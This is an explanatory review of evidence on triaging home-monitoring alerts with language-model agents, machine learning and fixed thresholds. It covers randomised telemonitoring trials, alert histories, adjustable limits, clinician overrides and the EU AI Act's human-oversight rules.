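The researchers tested Sentinel on stored readings, so no nurse acted on its ratings. They argue that earlier monitoring trials failed because data overwhelmed the staff, and that an agent could remove that obstacle. They describe Sentinel as "ready for deployment", but they did not measure whether it shortens the time to treatment or prevents hospital admissions, which they say will require prospective trials.

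Some information about what happened to the patients should exist because, as a safety measure, AnsibleHealth sent every reading that any reviewer called urgent or an emergency to its clinical team for evaluation. The preprint does not include the team's findings from contacting those patients, which would be a better reference standard than a vote among reviewers who disagreed so often.

AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and its founder and chief executive designed the system and wrote the manuscript. The six clinicians who supplied the reference standard are co-authors, and all the patients came from the company's programme. The researchers did not compare results by age, sex or race, and did not assess the actions Sentinel recommends along with its ratings. Since the results apply to one version of one model, a clinic that switched to another version or model would need to repeat the test.

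Each rating cost about 34 cents in model fees, or roughly $124,000 a year for 1,000 readings a day. This excludes maintenance, supervision and the staff who respond to the alerts. Running the agent only on readings that crossed a threshold would cut the fees, but the agent would then never rate readings within the thresholds.

### Other tests of language models on alerts

There appear to be no published prospective studies of a language model that triages home readings. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) finds a similar gap across medicine, with many technical tests but few prospective evaluations in routine care.

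NYU Langone Health in New York uses language models in a live home blood pressure programme that serves about 4,500 patients a month. *Integrating Generative AI into Remote Patient Monitoring* (Rodriguez, Andreadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that encourages patients to send readings, and a second tool that summarises trends and drafts messages for clinicians. The preprint reports that staff found the system useful. It gives no triage accuracy figures, because the models' task was to summarise and communicate.

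Other projects described as "agents" may contain little language-model judgement. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) presents a set of specialised agents that suppress false alerts from home monitors, but fixed rules made every decision in the version tested. The system suppressed 82 of 98 invented cases, all of which were false alerts by design, so the test could not show whether it would also suppress real ones. This matters because one of its rules accepts an oxygen level of 86% in a patient with COPD, below the usual target range of 88–92%.

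As a sensible precaution, their software labels each piece of data by its origin, such as a device, the patient or the medical record, and does not use a language model's inferences to decide whether to suppress an alert. In principle, this prevents an invented fact from silencing a real alert. Sentinel's ratings, by contrast, depend on a language model's interpretation throughout.

Adding a language model does not always improve on simpler methods. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes a test on wearable-sensor recordings containing 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation. A system that combined an ECG network with the timing of heartbeats missed 35 episodes and sent 3.4 false alerts an hour. When a language model made the final decision, the system missed 32 and sent 3.9 false alerts an hour. A basic rule using the pulse alone missed 23, with a similar rate of 4.1 false alerts an hour.

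The best prospective evidence comes from a hospital study, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), which tested a language model on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An existing program, COMPOSER, gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1. Above 0.75, the alert goes out whatever the language model finds. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculator then ranks the possible diagnoses, and the alert goes out only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

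The combined system ran live in two emergency departments in San Diego in May and June 2024, and the researchers analysed 754 visits. It produced 0.0086 false alerts per patient-hour, compared with 0.034 for COMPOSER alone. In a department with 20 patients, that is about 4 false alerts a day instead of 16. Sensitivity was 70.8% for both, but they may not have detected the same patients. COMPOSER alone sends an alert at a score of 0.6, and the language model could remove some alerts above that score and add others between 0.5 and 0.6.

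This design gives the language model much less power than Sentinel does. The model can't silence the highest-risk alerts, and it extracts facts from notes without making the final judgement. In an earlier test on stored records, a language model identifying sepsis from the notes alone had a sensitivity of only 34.4%. A home version could send every extreme reading straight to a nurse and reserve the agent for borderline ones. But the agent would have less information to work with, because a patient at home may have had no clinical contact for weeks, whereas emergency departments produce fresh notes and laboratory results within hours. The San Diego study did not measure whether patients did better.

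Ghanbari, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Data for: DETERIO-LLM*, applied the same idea to general deterioration, using stored records from 1,000 hospital patients. Having a language model reread the notes for borderline alerts removed 46.5% of the false positives in that range, with comparable sensitivity. At the setting the researchers considered best, 30.6% of alerts were correct, and the combined accuracy score implies that the system missed about half of the cases of deterioration (a sensitivity of about 48%). A language model that checks only borderline alerts can't find patients whose scores never reach the borderline range.

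## Trials that measured readmission and death

AnsibleHealth scored Sentinel against clinicians' ratings, which can't show whether handling alerts better helps patients live longer or stay out of hospital. Randomised trials can test this, and researchers have run several large trials of monitoring in people with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the lungs and legs. Two American trials found that monitoring did not reduce readmissions, while a German trial reported fewer deaths. AnsibleHealth argues that monitoring trials have failed because data overwhelmed the staff. If so, better triage could make monitoring work.

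### Two American trials without a benefit

Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010), in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, tested monitoring at 33 cardiology practices in a trial called Tele-HF. It enrolled 1,653 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous 30 days, and assigned half to monitoring. The monitored patients rang an automated phone line every day and used the keypad to answer questions about their weight and symptoms. Certain answers triggered an alert.

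Staff at the patient's own practice reviewed the answers every weekday except holidays. They had to contact every patient whose answers triggered an alert and record what they did. Researchers at Yale checked these records every two or three weeks and followed up on missing entries. The cardiologists receiving the alerts could change a patient's medicines or arrange a visit.

Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% of those who received usual care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 percentage points in favour of monitoring to 5.6 against it, so a large benefit is unlikely. Death rates were also almost equal, at 11.1% with monitoring and 11.4% with usual care.

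Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, suggested that Tele-HF might have failed because of its technology, low participation or the way staff handled out-of-range readings. They designed their own trial, BEAT-HF, to deal with these problems. It enrolled 1,437 patients (median age 73) at six academic medical centres in California. Before the monitored patients went home, a nurse taught them about heart failure and showed them how to use the equipment. The equipment automatically sent their weight, blood pressure and pulse, along with their answers to three questions about symptoms.

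Nurses at a call centre checked the data every day and rang patients whose readings crossed a limit. They also scheduled nine coaching calls with each patient over six months. If symptoms were worrying, the nurses encouraged the patient to contact a doctor and notified the doctor themselves. They could also send the patient to an emergency department. But the service was not directly integrated with the doctors' practices, so changing a patient's treatment usually depended on someone outside it.

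Readmissions within 180 days were again nearly equal, at 50.8% with monitoring and 49.2% with usual care. Fewer monitored patients died in the first 30 days (3.4% against 5.4%), but Ong and colleagues trace the difference to deaths in hospital after randomisation, before home monitoring could have helped. They also report better quality of life at 180 days, with a mean score of 28.5 for monitored patients and 32.6 for usual care, on a scale where lower is better. The two scores are reversed in their results table, which would mean that monitored patients had worse quality of life. Only 796 of the 1,437 patients supplied a score, so the finding would be uncertain even without this contradiction.

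### German trials with doctors on duty day and night

The German trial, TIM-HF2, followed 1,571 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure during the previous year. *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* describes how, for 12 months, the monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, pulse, oxygen level and an ECG every day, and rated how they felt from one to five. Doctors and specialist nurses at a telemedical centre reviewed the data from every patient and intervened when necessary. Software provided a simple form of triage, using conventional rules to decide whose data they should look at first.

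TIM-HF2 reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), which means the monitored patients died at a rate about 30% lower than the others. The interval is wide, and is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 50%.

*Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* attributes this success to the constant presence of clinicians, a plan for their response, and rapid changes in treatment when a patient got worse. The explanation is plausible, but an earlier trial in the same research programme also had a centre staffed at all hours by heart failure specialists and nurses, and its result for deaths was neutral. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* describes that trial, TIM-HF, which ran in four German states from 2008 to 2010.

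The two trials enrolled different patients. TIM-HF required a markedly weakened heart and a hospital stay for heart failure within the previous two years. TIM-HF2 accepted patients regardless of how strongly their hearts pumped, but required a hospital stay for heart failure within the previous year. Monitoring may help most in the months after a hospital stay, when patients are more likely to deteriorate. However, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF enrolled patients even sooner after a hospital stay and found no benefit, so recent illness can't be the whole explanation either.

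Researchers later used the stored TIM-HF2 data to develop an AI model that predicts hospital admissions. No patient's care in the trial depended on the model, so the trial's lower death rate is not evidence for AI triage.

### Did too many alerts cause the failures?

The alert counts from the two American trials don't suggest that staff had too many alerts to handle. In Tele-HF, 826 monitored patients triggered 29,163 alerts over 180 days, an average of one per patient every five days. The full Copenhagen filter left about nine per patient per day. If an average Tele-HF practice had monitored all 25 of its patients at once, its staff would have had about seven alerts to follow up each weekday. The practices enrolled patients over about three years, so the usual number was probably lower.

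In BEAT-HF, 18,531 readings crossed a limit over about two and a half years, or about 21 a day for the whole call centre. The paper names five nurses who cared for patients after discharge. Even if only two were on duty, each would have had about ten readings a day to follow up, and together they would have had about four coaching calls a day.

These averages can hide busy days and patients who triggered many alerts. A quarter of Tele-HF's patients triggered 54 or more. Alert fatigue also depends on how many alerts prove useless, and neither paper reports the share that needed action or the time staff took to respond. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians did not record their responses systematically. The counts make overload an unlikely main explanation, but they can't show how carefully staff considered each alert.

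Trials of implanted heart devices provide some support for sending fewer alerts. The 664 patients in IN-TIME had defibrillators that transmitted data daily, and a central unit drew the clinics' attention to important events. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* reports that the unit forwarded 4.0 transmissions per patient per year. Tele-HF generated about 71 alerts a year. IN-TIME had a positive result on a combined measure of death, hospital admission, and changes in how patients functioned and felt.

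But IN-TIME also used different signals, and another trial of implanted devices found no benefit. *Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices* reports on REM-HF, in which researchers assigned 1,650 English patients to active monitoring or usual care. Over a median of 2.8 years, 42.4% of the monitored patients died or had an unplanned cardiovascular admission, compared with 40.8% of those receiving usual care.

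Staff can neglect alerts for reasons other than their number. In OptiLink HF, implanted devices measured electrical resistance across the chest, which falls as fluid builds up, and doctors received alerts by text message. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care* reports that the doctors took few actions in response and often acted late. A filter might have made those alerts easier to notice, but making a nurse clearly responsible for answering them might also have helped.

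Several other differences could explain why TIM-HF2 succeeded, as the table shows.

| Trial | Last hospital stay for heart failure | Data sent daily | Who reviewed the data | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Within 30 days | Weight and symptoms | The patient's own cardiology practice, on weekdays | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.30) |
| BEAT-HF | Enrolled during the stay | Weight, blood pressure, pulse and symptoms | Call-centre nurses, who referred problems to doctors | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.15) |
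| TIM-HF2 | Within a year | Weight, blood pressure, pulse, oxygen, ECG and well-being | Doctors and nurses at a 24-hour centre | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.96) |

Staff in TIM-HF2 received more kinds of data than staff in the American trials, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much data was the problem. TIM-HF2's staff may also have had more time for each patient, and they could start treatment themselves. Comparing the trials can't separate the effect of fewer alerts from the effects of more staff, better signals and faster treatment.

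Better alert filtering could not have fixed low participation. In Tele-HF, about one in seven patients never called the phone line. Among those who did, the share who called at least three times a week fell from 90.2% in the first week to 55.1% in the last. In BEAT-HF, only 55.4% of patients sent data on more than half of the first 30 days. Software can't rank readings that patients never send. It could flag the missing readings, but staff in both trials already contacted patients who stopped taking part. Good participation isn't enough either, since only 4.3% of patients dropped out of REM-HF and monitoring still didn't improve outcomes.

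The readings themselves may also have been poor warnings. Ong and colleagues point out that body weight is an unreliable guide to the pressure inside the heart, which rises as heart failure worsens. If a patient's weight doesn't change before a crisis, sorting weight alerts more carefully won't show that one is coming.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. The confidence intervals of all three trials include every hazard ratio between 0.73 and 0.96. Monitoring might therefore have reduced deaths moderately in each trial, with Tele-HF and BEAT-HF too small to detect it. Those two trials also followed patients for 180 days instead of a year. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients, likewise found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure.

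### ACCOMPLISH: answered alerts but no fewer readmissions

ACCOMPLISH tested monitoring of patients after sepsis, pneumonia and similar infections. According to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, many of these patients return to hospital, often with another infection. The trial had 1,286 participants, fewer than Tele-HF, BEAT-HF or TIM-HF2, although UPMC (2026), the Pittsburgh health system whose researchers took part, calls it the largest randomised trial ever of remote patient monitoring.

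The ACCOMPLISH trial compared usual care with four versions of monitoring, which combined a shorter or longer set of questions with a standard or enhanced response team (HealthDay, 2026). ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparative Effectiveness of Readmission Reduction Interventions for Individuals with Sepsis or Pneumonia* lists the same question sets and teams among the treatments. The trial therefore tested questionnaires and response teams, not AI triage.

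None of the four versions reduced readmissions within 90 days, according to UPMC. ReachMD reports that the control patients received structured telephone support, so the trial measured what monitoring added to phone calls rather than to no follow-up. Some of the benefit of monitoring may come from regular contact with a nurse, which both groups had.

ReachMD reports that patients in every group of the trial spent a median of 90 out of 90 days at home. At least half the patients in each group were therefore at home for the whole period, so no treatment could have raised the median. Readmission is more informative here because many patients could still have avoided a return to hospital.

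Individual versions of monitoring could still have had moderate effects. The trial had 399 patients in usual care and 887 in monitoring, or about 222 for each of the four versions. If 40% of patients were readmitted, the margin of error for comparing one version with usual care would be about plus or minus eight percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a version that prevented five readmissions per 100 patients.

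AMJ's *Remote Monitoring After Sepsis* reports that nurses responded to more than 94% of alerts. This is probably the clearest evidence that keeping up with alerts is not enough to improve patients' outcomes. In this programme, a filter that led nurses to answer every alert would have added responses to fewer than 6% of them, though it might still have helped nurses respond faster or freed time for longer conversations. Some patients told the researchers that the standard questionnaires frustrated them and that they had little personal connection with the call-centre staff.

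UPMC also reports higher readmission rates among older patients who received monitoring, which the researchers say needs immediate clinical attention. Monitoring may have led to unnecessary admissions, or nurses may have found relapses that would otherwise have gone untreated. The difference could also be chance, since results within one age group are less reliable than the overall result. Data on deaths and recovery among these patients would help distinguish these explanations. The finding matters for triage because a system that flags more patients may also send more of them to hospital, and readmission rates alone don't show whether they needed to go.

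### A Spanish trial in which software closed most alerts

One randomised trial included automatic filtering. Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility*, studied people isolating at home with Covid-19 in Valladolid, Spain. All the patients received phone calls from primary care staff and reported their symptoms in an app three times a day. Patients in the monitored group also received a smartwatch and a fingertip oxygen sensor.

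These devices produced 60,618 alerts from 103 patients. The system closed 57,657 of them as "technological" without involving staff. The paper reports this share as 94.86%, but its counts give 95.1%. The remaining 2,961 alerts went to clinicians, about 29 per patient. If patients wore the devices for ten days, the length of the planned telephone follow-up, staff would have received about three alerts per patient per day. That is close to the number from the ordinary thresholds in Boston, so the 95% reduction is better evidence of noisy devices than of a light final workload.

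Patients did some of the filtering in the trial, although Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues credit AI with managing the alerts. When a reading crossed a limit, the app could ask the patient a question, such as whether they were exercising, and the answer could cancel the alert. Sigvardt and colleagues cite the trial in their Copenhagen paper as a case of automatic resolution but do not mention these questions. Asking the patient is a simple and sensible way to interpret a fast pulse, but it is less safe for someone who is confused, asleep or too breathless to use a phone.

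Similarly, the system passed a severe alert to the emergency service only if the patient confirmed it, which happened with 5 of 405. Primary care staff checked the other 400 on their dashboard and rang the patient in 67% of cases, or about 268 times. The emergency service rang all five patients who confirmed an alert and decided that none needed further care. By the usual definition of an actionable alert, all five alerts were false, but the researchers conclude that no false alert led to an unnecessary escalation, and Sigvardt and colleagues repeat the claim.

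The trial can't show whether the filter was safe. No patient in the analysis developed pneumonia, entered hospital or died, so there was no such case for the filter to miss. Most of the patients were vaccinated, and only nine of the 247 were over 65.

The analysis also left out 67 of the 170 people assigned to monitoring and 28 of the 172 controls because they did not complete the protocol. In the monitored group, the main reason was that couriers could not deliver the devices. Anyone who left the study because they became seriously ill would also have been missing from the results.

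The researchers randomly assigned people to have both a smartwatch and an oxygen sensor or neither. The same software filtered every monitored patient's alerts, so the trial had no group whose clinicians saw unfiltered alerts. Its 95% figure is a count from live use, and the randomisation does not strengthen it.

### What a trial of AI triage would need

None of the trials described here compared two groups that had the same monitoring and staff and differed only in how software selected alerts. SUPPORT-HF2, a British trial with 202 heart failure patients, came closest. *Explaining the mixed findings of a randomised controlled trial of telehealth* describes how patients in both groups sent daily readings and symptom reports. In one group, software ranked the patients by risk and sent tailored alerts to a cardiologist and specialist nurses, who recommended changes in treatment. In the other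 group, the system recorded the readings, but neither the software nor the specialist team processed them.

The trial tested the ranking and the specialist team together, so either could explain any difference between the groups. The trial also aimed to improve the use of recommended medicines, and 202 patients would be too few to detect a realistic change in deaths.

A hypothetical example shows how many patients a direct test would need. Suppose that 270 of every 1,000 patients would return to hospital with heart failure within six months, the rate in Tele-HF's usual-care group. Suppose also that monitoring sends a timely alert for 60% of them, that staff respond promptly to 80% of those alerts, and that treatment prevents the admission in half of the cases where they do. Monitoring would then prevent about 65 admissions per 1,000 patients.

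If a filter shortens the list and staff respond promptly to 95% of the true alerts, the number of admissions prevented rises to about 77 per 1,000 patients, an increase of 12. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group, roughly twenty times as many as Tele-HF had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A neutral result from a trial of ordinary size would therefore not show that the filter was useless.

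In the same example, hiding just one in six true alerts would be enough to cancel the filter's benefit. Monitoring would warn staff about 50% of the patients heading for an admission instead of 60%, and even with the faster response it would prevent about 64 admissions, no more than before. The machine-learning system in Boston lost 40% of useful alerts, though it may have missed a smaller share of patients.

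A smaller trial could measure the time from an abnormal reading to a change in treatment, and check every suppressed alert against what happened to the patient. It would also have to randomise clinics or teams of nurses instead of individual patients, because alert fatigue comes from a nurse's whole list of alerts. If a nurse looked after some patients with the filter and some without it, the shorter list could help the nurse respond better to both groups, which would make the filter look less effective than it was.

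## What clinicians can see, adjust and override

A clinic that installs a filter today has no such trial to rely on, so its own staff have to notice when the software hides or misjudges a patient who needs help. Companies offer features meant to make this possible. Prevounce, which sells remote monitoring software, writes that clinicians must be able to review alert histories, adjust thresholds and override recommendations, and that these features protect against automation bias, but it cites no evidence for any of them. It also writes that constant human oversight of low-risk patients isn't practical, which weakens its case, because the features only help if somebody uses them.

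### Alert histories

An alert history records what the software received, what it decided and what staff did next. Staff mostly consult it after the event, so it is more useful for finding recurring errors than for protecting the first patient affected.

Suppose a patient's oxygen level is 89% at 7am, the software rates the reading harmless, and the patient is in hospital by evening. To investigate, the clinic needs a record of the reading and its time, the other information the software used (such as the patient's usual level or a diagnosis of COPD), the rating, and the reason for it. The record should also show who opened the alert, when, and what they did. It should include the software version and the limits in force that morning, because both may have changed since then.

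The Philadelphia clinic lacked much of that last item. Lee and colleagues counted 196 alerts after which clinicians changed nothing and gave no reason. They found no written response to 130 of these, and only an acknowledgment of the other 66. An automatic log of who opened each message would have distinguished the alerts nobody read from those somebody read but did not act on.

An alert can also include a short history of readings. The Philadelphia messages listed five to ten recent readings in order, including normal ones, so that a clinician could see whether a high value was part of a trend. The trial did not compare these messages with plainer ones, so it can't show whether the extra readings improved decisions.

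A history must include suppressed alerts, or it will show only the mistakes that clinicians could already see. Checking every suppressed alert would use up the time the filter saves, but checking a random sample takes much less. Suppose a filter hides 1,000 alerts a month. If staff check 60 and find none that needed action, they can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the hidden alerts needed action, which still allows for up to 50 missed alerts. If they check 300 and find none, the limit falls to about 1%, or ten alerts. At two minutes each, those 300 checks would take ten hours, while handling all 1,000 alerts at five minutes each would have taken 83.

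The Rotterdam clinic's experience is some evidence that a history of alerts is useful. The clinic reviewed past alerts, found the 25 patients who caused nearly half the work, and made changes for 13 of them. But van Steenkiste and colleagues did not report how many alerts those patients sent afterwards.

### Keeping filtered episodes open to checking

van Krimpen, John and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*, make the case for access to filtered alerts in pacemakers and defibrillators. They trained a neural network on episodes that these devices had flagged as possible atrial fibrillation. Some episodes show atrial fibrillation or a related fast rhythm. Others show electrical noise, or a signal from the heart's lower chambers that the device has mistaken for one from the upper chambers.

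The researchers propose that software filter out only the episodes it classifies with high probability and leave the rest to staff. Clinicians should still be able to check what the software filtered, and should remain responsible for clinical decisions.

Their results support the part about probability. They tested the network on 4,271 episodes from a hospital in Saint-Etienne whose data had not been used in training. The published percentages imply that, with no minimum probability, the network rejected 54 episodes as noise or misread signals, and that 27 of those were real. When the researchers accepted only classifications with a probability above 95%, the network rejected 18 episodes, all correctly. The 27 real episodes it had previously rejected fell below the cutoff and were among the 346 left for staff.

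The test is weaker evidence of how often a confident rejection would be wrong. Only 36 of the 4,271 episodes were false, and 3,125 of the real ones came from six patients. All 18 rejections were correct, but with so few, the true error rate among rejected episodes could still be as high as about 15%. Almost all of the 92% reduction in workload that van Krimpen and colleagues report comes from the network confirming real episodes, not from removing false ones.

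The studies did not test whether clinicians would look at filtered episodes or catch errors in them. SmartECG labels rejected episodes but keeps them in view, whereas AccuRhythm hides them, so a clinician needs a reason to look for them.

### Who sets the limits

An alert limit can apply to a whole programme, a group of patients or one person. A programme-wide limit is easy to maintain, but a badly chosen one affects every patient. A personal limit suits the patient better, but staff have to remember why they set it and when to review it.

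In Rotterdam, patients whose treatment is still changing follow one of four schemes, with blood pressure targets from 180/110 down to 150/95, and stable patients follow a fifth, with a target of 140/90. When a patient's readings meet the target, the software moves the patient to another scheme without waiting for a nurse. Automatically tightening limits is fairly safe because the worst result is extra alerts, but loosening them automatically is riskier. For example, the adaptive baseline that AnsibleHealth compared with Sentinel came to treat patients' high readings as normal.

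The clinicians who designed the Rotterdam programme also decided which alerts the platform could close by itself and which had to go to a nurse. The clinic based personal limits on medical decisions, such as accepting a higher blood pressure in someone who could not tolerate the drugs. A clinic could reasonably let nurses tighten a limit on their own but require a doctor's agreement to loosen it, though van Steenkiste and colleagues did not compare ways of dividing that authority.

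### Raising one limit by 5 mmHg

Van Steenkiste and colleagues set out a framework for reducing alerts, based on their own data, seven published studies and their clinical experience. It has four steps:

1. Give patients reliable equipment and make sure they measure correctly.
2. Automate routine messages, study which alerts lead to action, and adjust the limits.
3. Find the patients or groups who send the most alerts, and consider personal limits or schedules for them.
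4. Review how staff divide and process the work.

The researchers did not test the framework as a whole, but they calculated how different limits would have changed one year's alerts. For example, with the limit for diastolic blood pressure (the lower number) at 105 mmHg, nurses handled 1,023 diastolic alerts, and 297 of them led to a call or message to the patient. A limit of 110 would have removed 481 alerts and left 542. According to the paper, 33% of those 542, or about 179, had led to a call or message, so about 118 of the removed alerts must have led to one too.

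The same calculation for each of the limits they considered gives the following estimates.

| Diastolic reading (mmHg) | Alerts | Led to a call or message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105–109 | 481 | 118 | 25% |
| 110–114 | 307 | 85 | 28% |
| 115–119 | 142 | 47 | 33% |
| 120 or more | 93 | 47 | 50% |

(The paper's own table lists 465 clinical actions for a limit of 120, although there were only 297 in total. The researchers seem to have multiplied their percentages by the number of alerts removed instead of the number left.)

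Van Steenkiste and colleagues consider the change to 110 relatively safe because the share of alerts needing clinical action rises only slightly, from 29% to 33%. However, such a small rise means that the higher limit removes useful alerts almost as readily as useless ones. If it had removed only alerts that needed no action, all 297 useful ones would be among the 542 left, and the share would have risen to 55%.

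Part of the projected time saving comes from contacting fewer patients. The researchers estimate that a limit of 110 would save 2,993 minutes a year, or about 50 hours. They assume that each call or message takes ten minutes, so 1,180 of those minutes would come from nurses no longer contacting patients about the 118 alerts that had led to a call or message.

The 118 useful alerts lost could represent fewer than 118 missed patients, because nurses deal with all of a patient's alerts from one day together, and several may have led to the same phone call. The platform also sends a separate alert when a series of readings is off target, and that alert would remain for someone whose diastolic pressure stayed at 107. Only about a third of the programme's calls and messages changed treatment. If that share applied here, about 37 of the 118 alerts would have been linked to a treatment change. The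 daily grouping also makes the estimated time saving too high, because the calculation counts the time for each alert separately even when a nurse would handle several together.

The researchers also report no emergency admissions or major cardiovascular events in the programme under the existing limits. This doesn't show that higher limits would be safe.

Personal limits look like a better trade-off. Looser limits for three patients would have removed 265 alerts, more than half as many as the new diastolic limit would have removed across all 174 patients. Clinicians had a medical reason for each of the three changes. But this figure is also a projection, and the paper does not report how many of those 265 alerts had led to a call or message.

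### How repeated loosening hides decline

A woman with COPD might usually have an oxygen level of 92%, with an alert limit of 90%. In March her readings fall to 89% and trigger an alert most mornings. She feels no worse, so a nurse lowers the limit to 88%. In May she measures 87%, and a different nurse lowers it to 86%. By July her level is 86% and triggers no alerts. Each nurse made a small change that seemed reasonable, but together they accepted a six-point fall that no doctor had considered.

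An alert history would help if it showed the original limit beside the current one, with the date and reason for each change. A clinic could also make personal limits expire, so someone has to renew them, and set a floor that only a doctor can lower. Van Steenkiste and colleagues recommend making personal limits temporary and regularly reassessing any change, but they did not test either.

### Adjusting a system that learns

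With a neural network, staff can adjust how sure the software must be before it acts alone. The effect varies from one hospital to another. On one set of 3,585 episodes from Bordeaux, van Krimpen and colleagues found that a cutoff of 90% left 267 episodes for staff, and the software made 46 errors on the rest. Raising the cutoff to 95% left 442 for staff and reduced the errors to 28, so staff had to review about ten more episodes for each error avoided. In Saint-Etienne, the same change more than doubled the number of episodes for staff, from 164 to 346, but errors stayed at two. The Bordeaux figures are for a single network and the Saint-Etienne figures for four combined, which could explain some of the difference, but a clinic would still be wise to check a cutoff on its own patients before adopting it.

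A language model is harder to adjust, because its instructions do not work like a numerical limit. In *From Days to Minutes*, the preprint on Sentinel, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) told the agent not to escalate a case solely because nobody had contacted the patient recently. Lack of contact was still the main theme in about 15 of the 105 cases that the agent rated too high, although the agent may have had other reasons as well and so did not necessarily break the rule.

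Sentinel also flags normal readings in patients whose earlier readings varied widely. The researchers call this a "tunable parameter" and expect to correct it without making the agent less sensitive, but they haven't shown this. A clinic that changes a sentence in the agent's instructions can't calculate the effect in advance, whereas van Steenkiste and colleagues could do so for a blood pressure limit. The clinic would have to rerun the agent on stored readings, including ones it had previously rated correctly.

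### Raising, lowering and switching off

Clinicians can override a system by raising the urgency of a case, lowering it, or switching the filter off.

Clinicians can correct undertriage by raising a case's rating, but only if the system shows them the case and they see it in time. Sentinel's "monitor" rating allows up to 14 days for review, and the agent gave that rating to ten readings that most of the clinicians had considered urgent. A nurse who noticed the mistake on day 12 could raise the rating, but by then the patient might have been in hospital for a week. To catch such mistakes in time, a clinic would need to scan the lower part of the queue every day, which would take up some of the time the ranking was supposed to save.

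Lowering a case's priority corrects overtriage and clears the queue for other patients, but a hurried nurse may dismiss a real emergency. The decision may apply only to that alert or to later ones as well. If the software learns from each dismissal, a nurse who closes a low-oxygen alert because the patient has just climbed the stairs may unknowingly loosen that patient's alert limit.

Switching the filter off deals with a fault that affects many patients, such as a bad software update, but it also brings back the unfiltered alerts. In the Boston comparison, a service with 100 patients would go from 77 alerts a day under machine learning to 317 under thresholds. At five minutes per alert, the daily work would rise from about 6 hours to 26. A clinic that had reduced its staff to match the lower number of alerts could not keep the filter off for long, so the switch protects patients only if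 the clinic has a plan for extra staff.

None of the studies of home monitoring described so far compared a system that allowed overrides with the same system without them.

### What override rates measure

Kim and colleagues report that clinicians override 37.9% to 59.6% of alerts in remote monitoring and decision support, and present this as evidence of alert fatigue. The two figures come from separate studies, only one of which measured overrides. Neither study examined an AI triage system.

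The lower figure comes from Philadelphia, where clinicians did not change care after 209 of 552 alerts. The alerts were messages in the medical record and contained no recommendation that clinicians could reject. Clinicians recorded a reason, such as an upcoming appointment, in 13 cases. The reviewing physicians could infer a reason for many of the others, which left 90 alerts (16% of all 552) unexplained. That number is uncertain because Lee and colleagues counted an alert as explained even if only one of the two reviewers could find a reason.

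The higher figure does measure overrides, but of a pop-up shown during clinic visits, not of alerts about home readings. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the pop-up in a trial across 15 primary care clinics. The pop-up appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it usually proposed starting a drug or raising the dose. The doctor had to accept the proposal, postpone it to the next visit, or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 pop-ups (59.6%) and postponed another 182.

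In 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor's chosen reason was to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are sensible steps before prescribing rather than refusals, and the pop-up had appeared before the visit had properly begun. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Other comments pointed to faulty recommendations, such as a drug that had already caused the patient a severe allergic reaction. But a doctor can also pick a reason from a list just to close the window, so the recorded reasons don't prove that anyone thought about the advice.

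The pop-up seems to have worked despite the overrides. Doctors ordered treatment or tests in line with its recommendations for 49.9% of patients in the pop-up group, compared with 34.6% under usual care, and blood pressure fell significantly more in the pop-up group. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors closed the window and placed the order later. Judging the pop-up by its override rate would treat those cases as failures.

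Forcing doctors to respond to the pop-up also appears to have led them to prescribe a drug through it by mistake in four cases, each discovered when the patient contacted them. A home-monitoring system that makes nurses justify every override would produce a fuller alert history, but some nurses might accept a rating just to move on.

A high override rate can therefore mean poor alerts or poor attention. For example, two hypothetical clinics each override 60 of 100 alerts. In the first, 2 of the 60 patients needed help, so the nurses were mostly right and the clinic needs better alerts. In the second, 20 of the 60 needed help, so the nurses were dismissing real problems. Poor alerts can also lead to poor attention, and the second clinic's nurses may have stopped looking after months of them. To tell the clinics apart, someone has to review the overridden alerts and find out what happened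 to the patients, preferably without knowing what the nurse decided. A low rate needs the same check, because it could reflect good alerts or staff who accept whatever the software recommends.

### European and American rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

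These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but the EU postponed them in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

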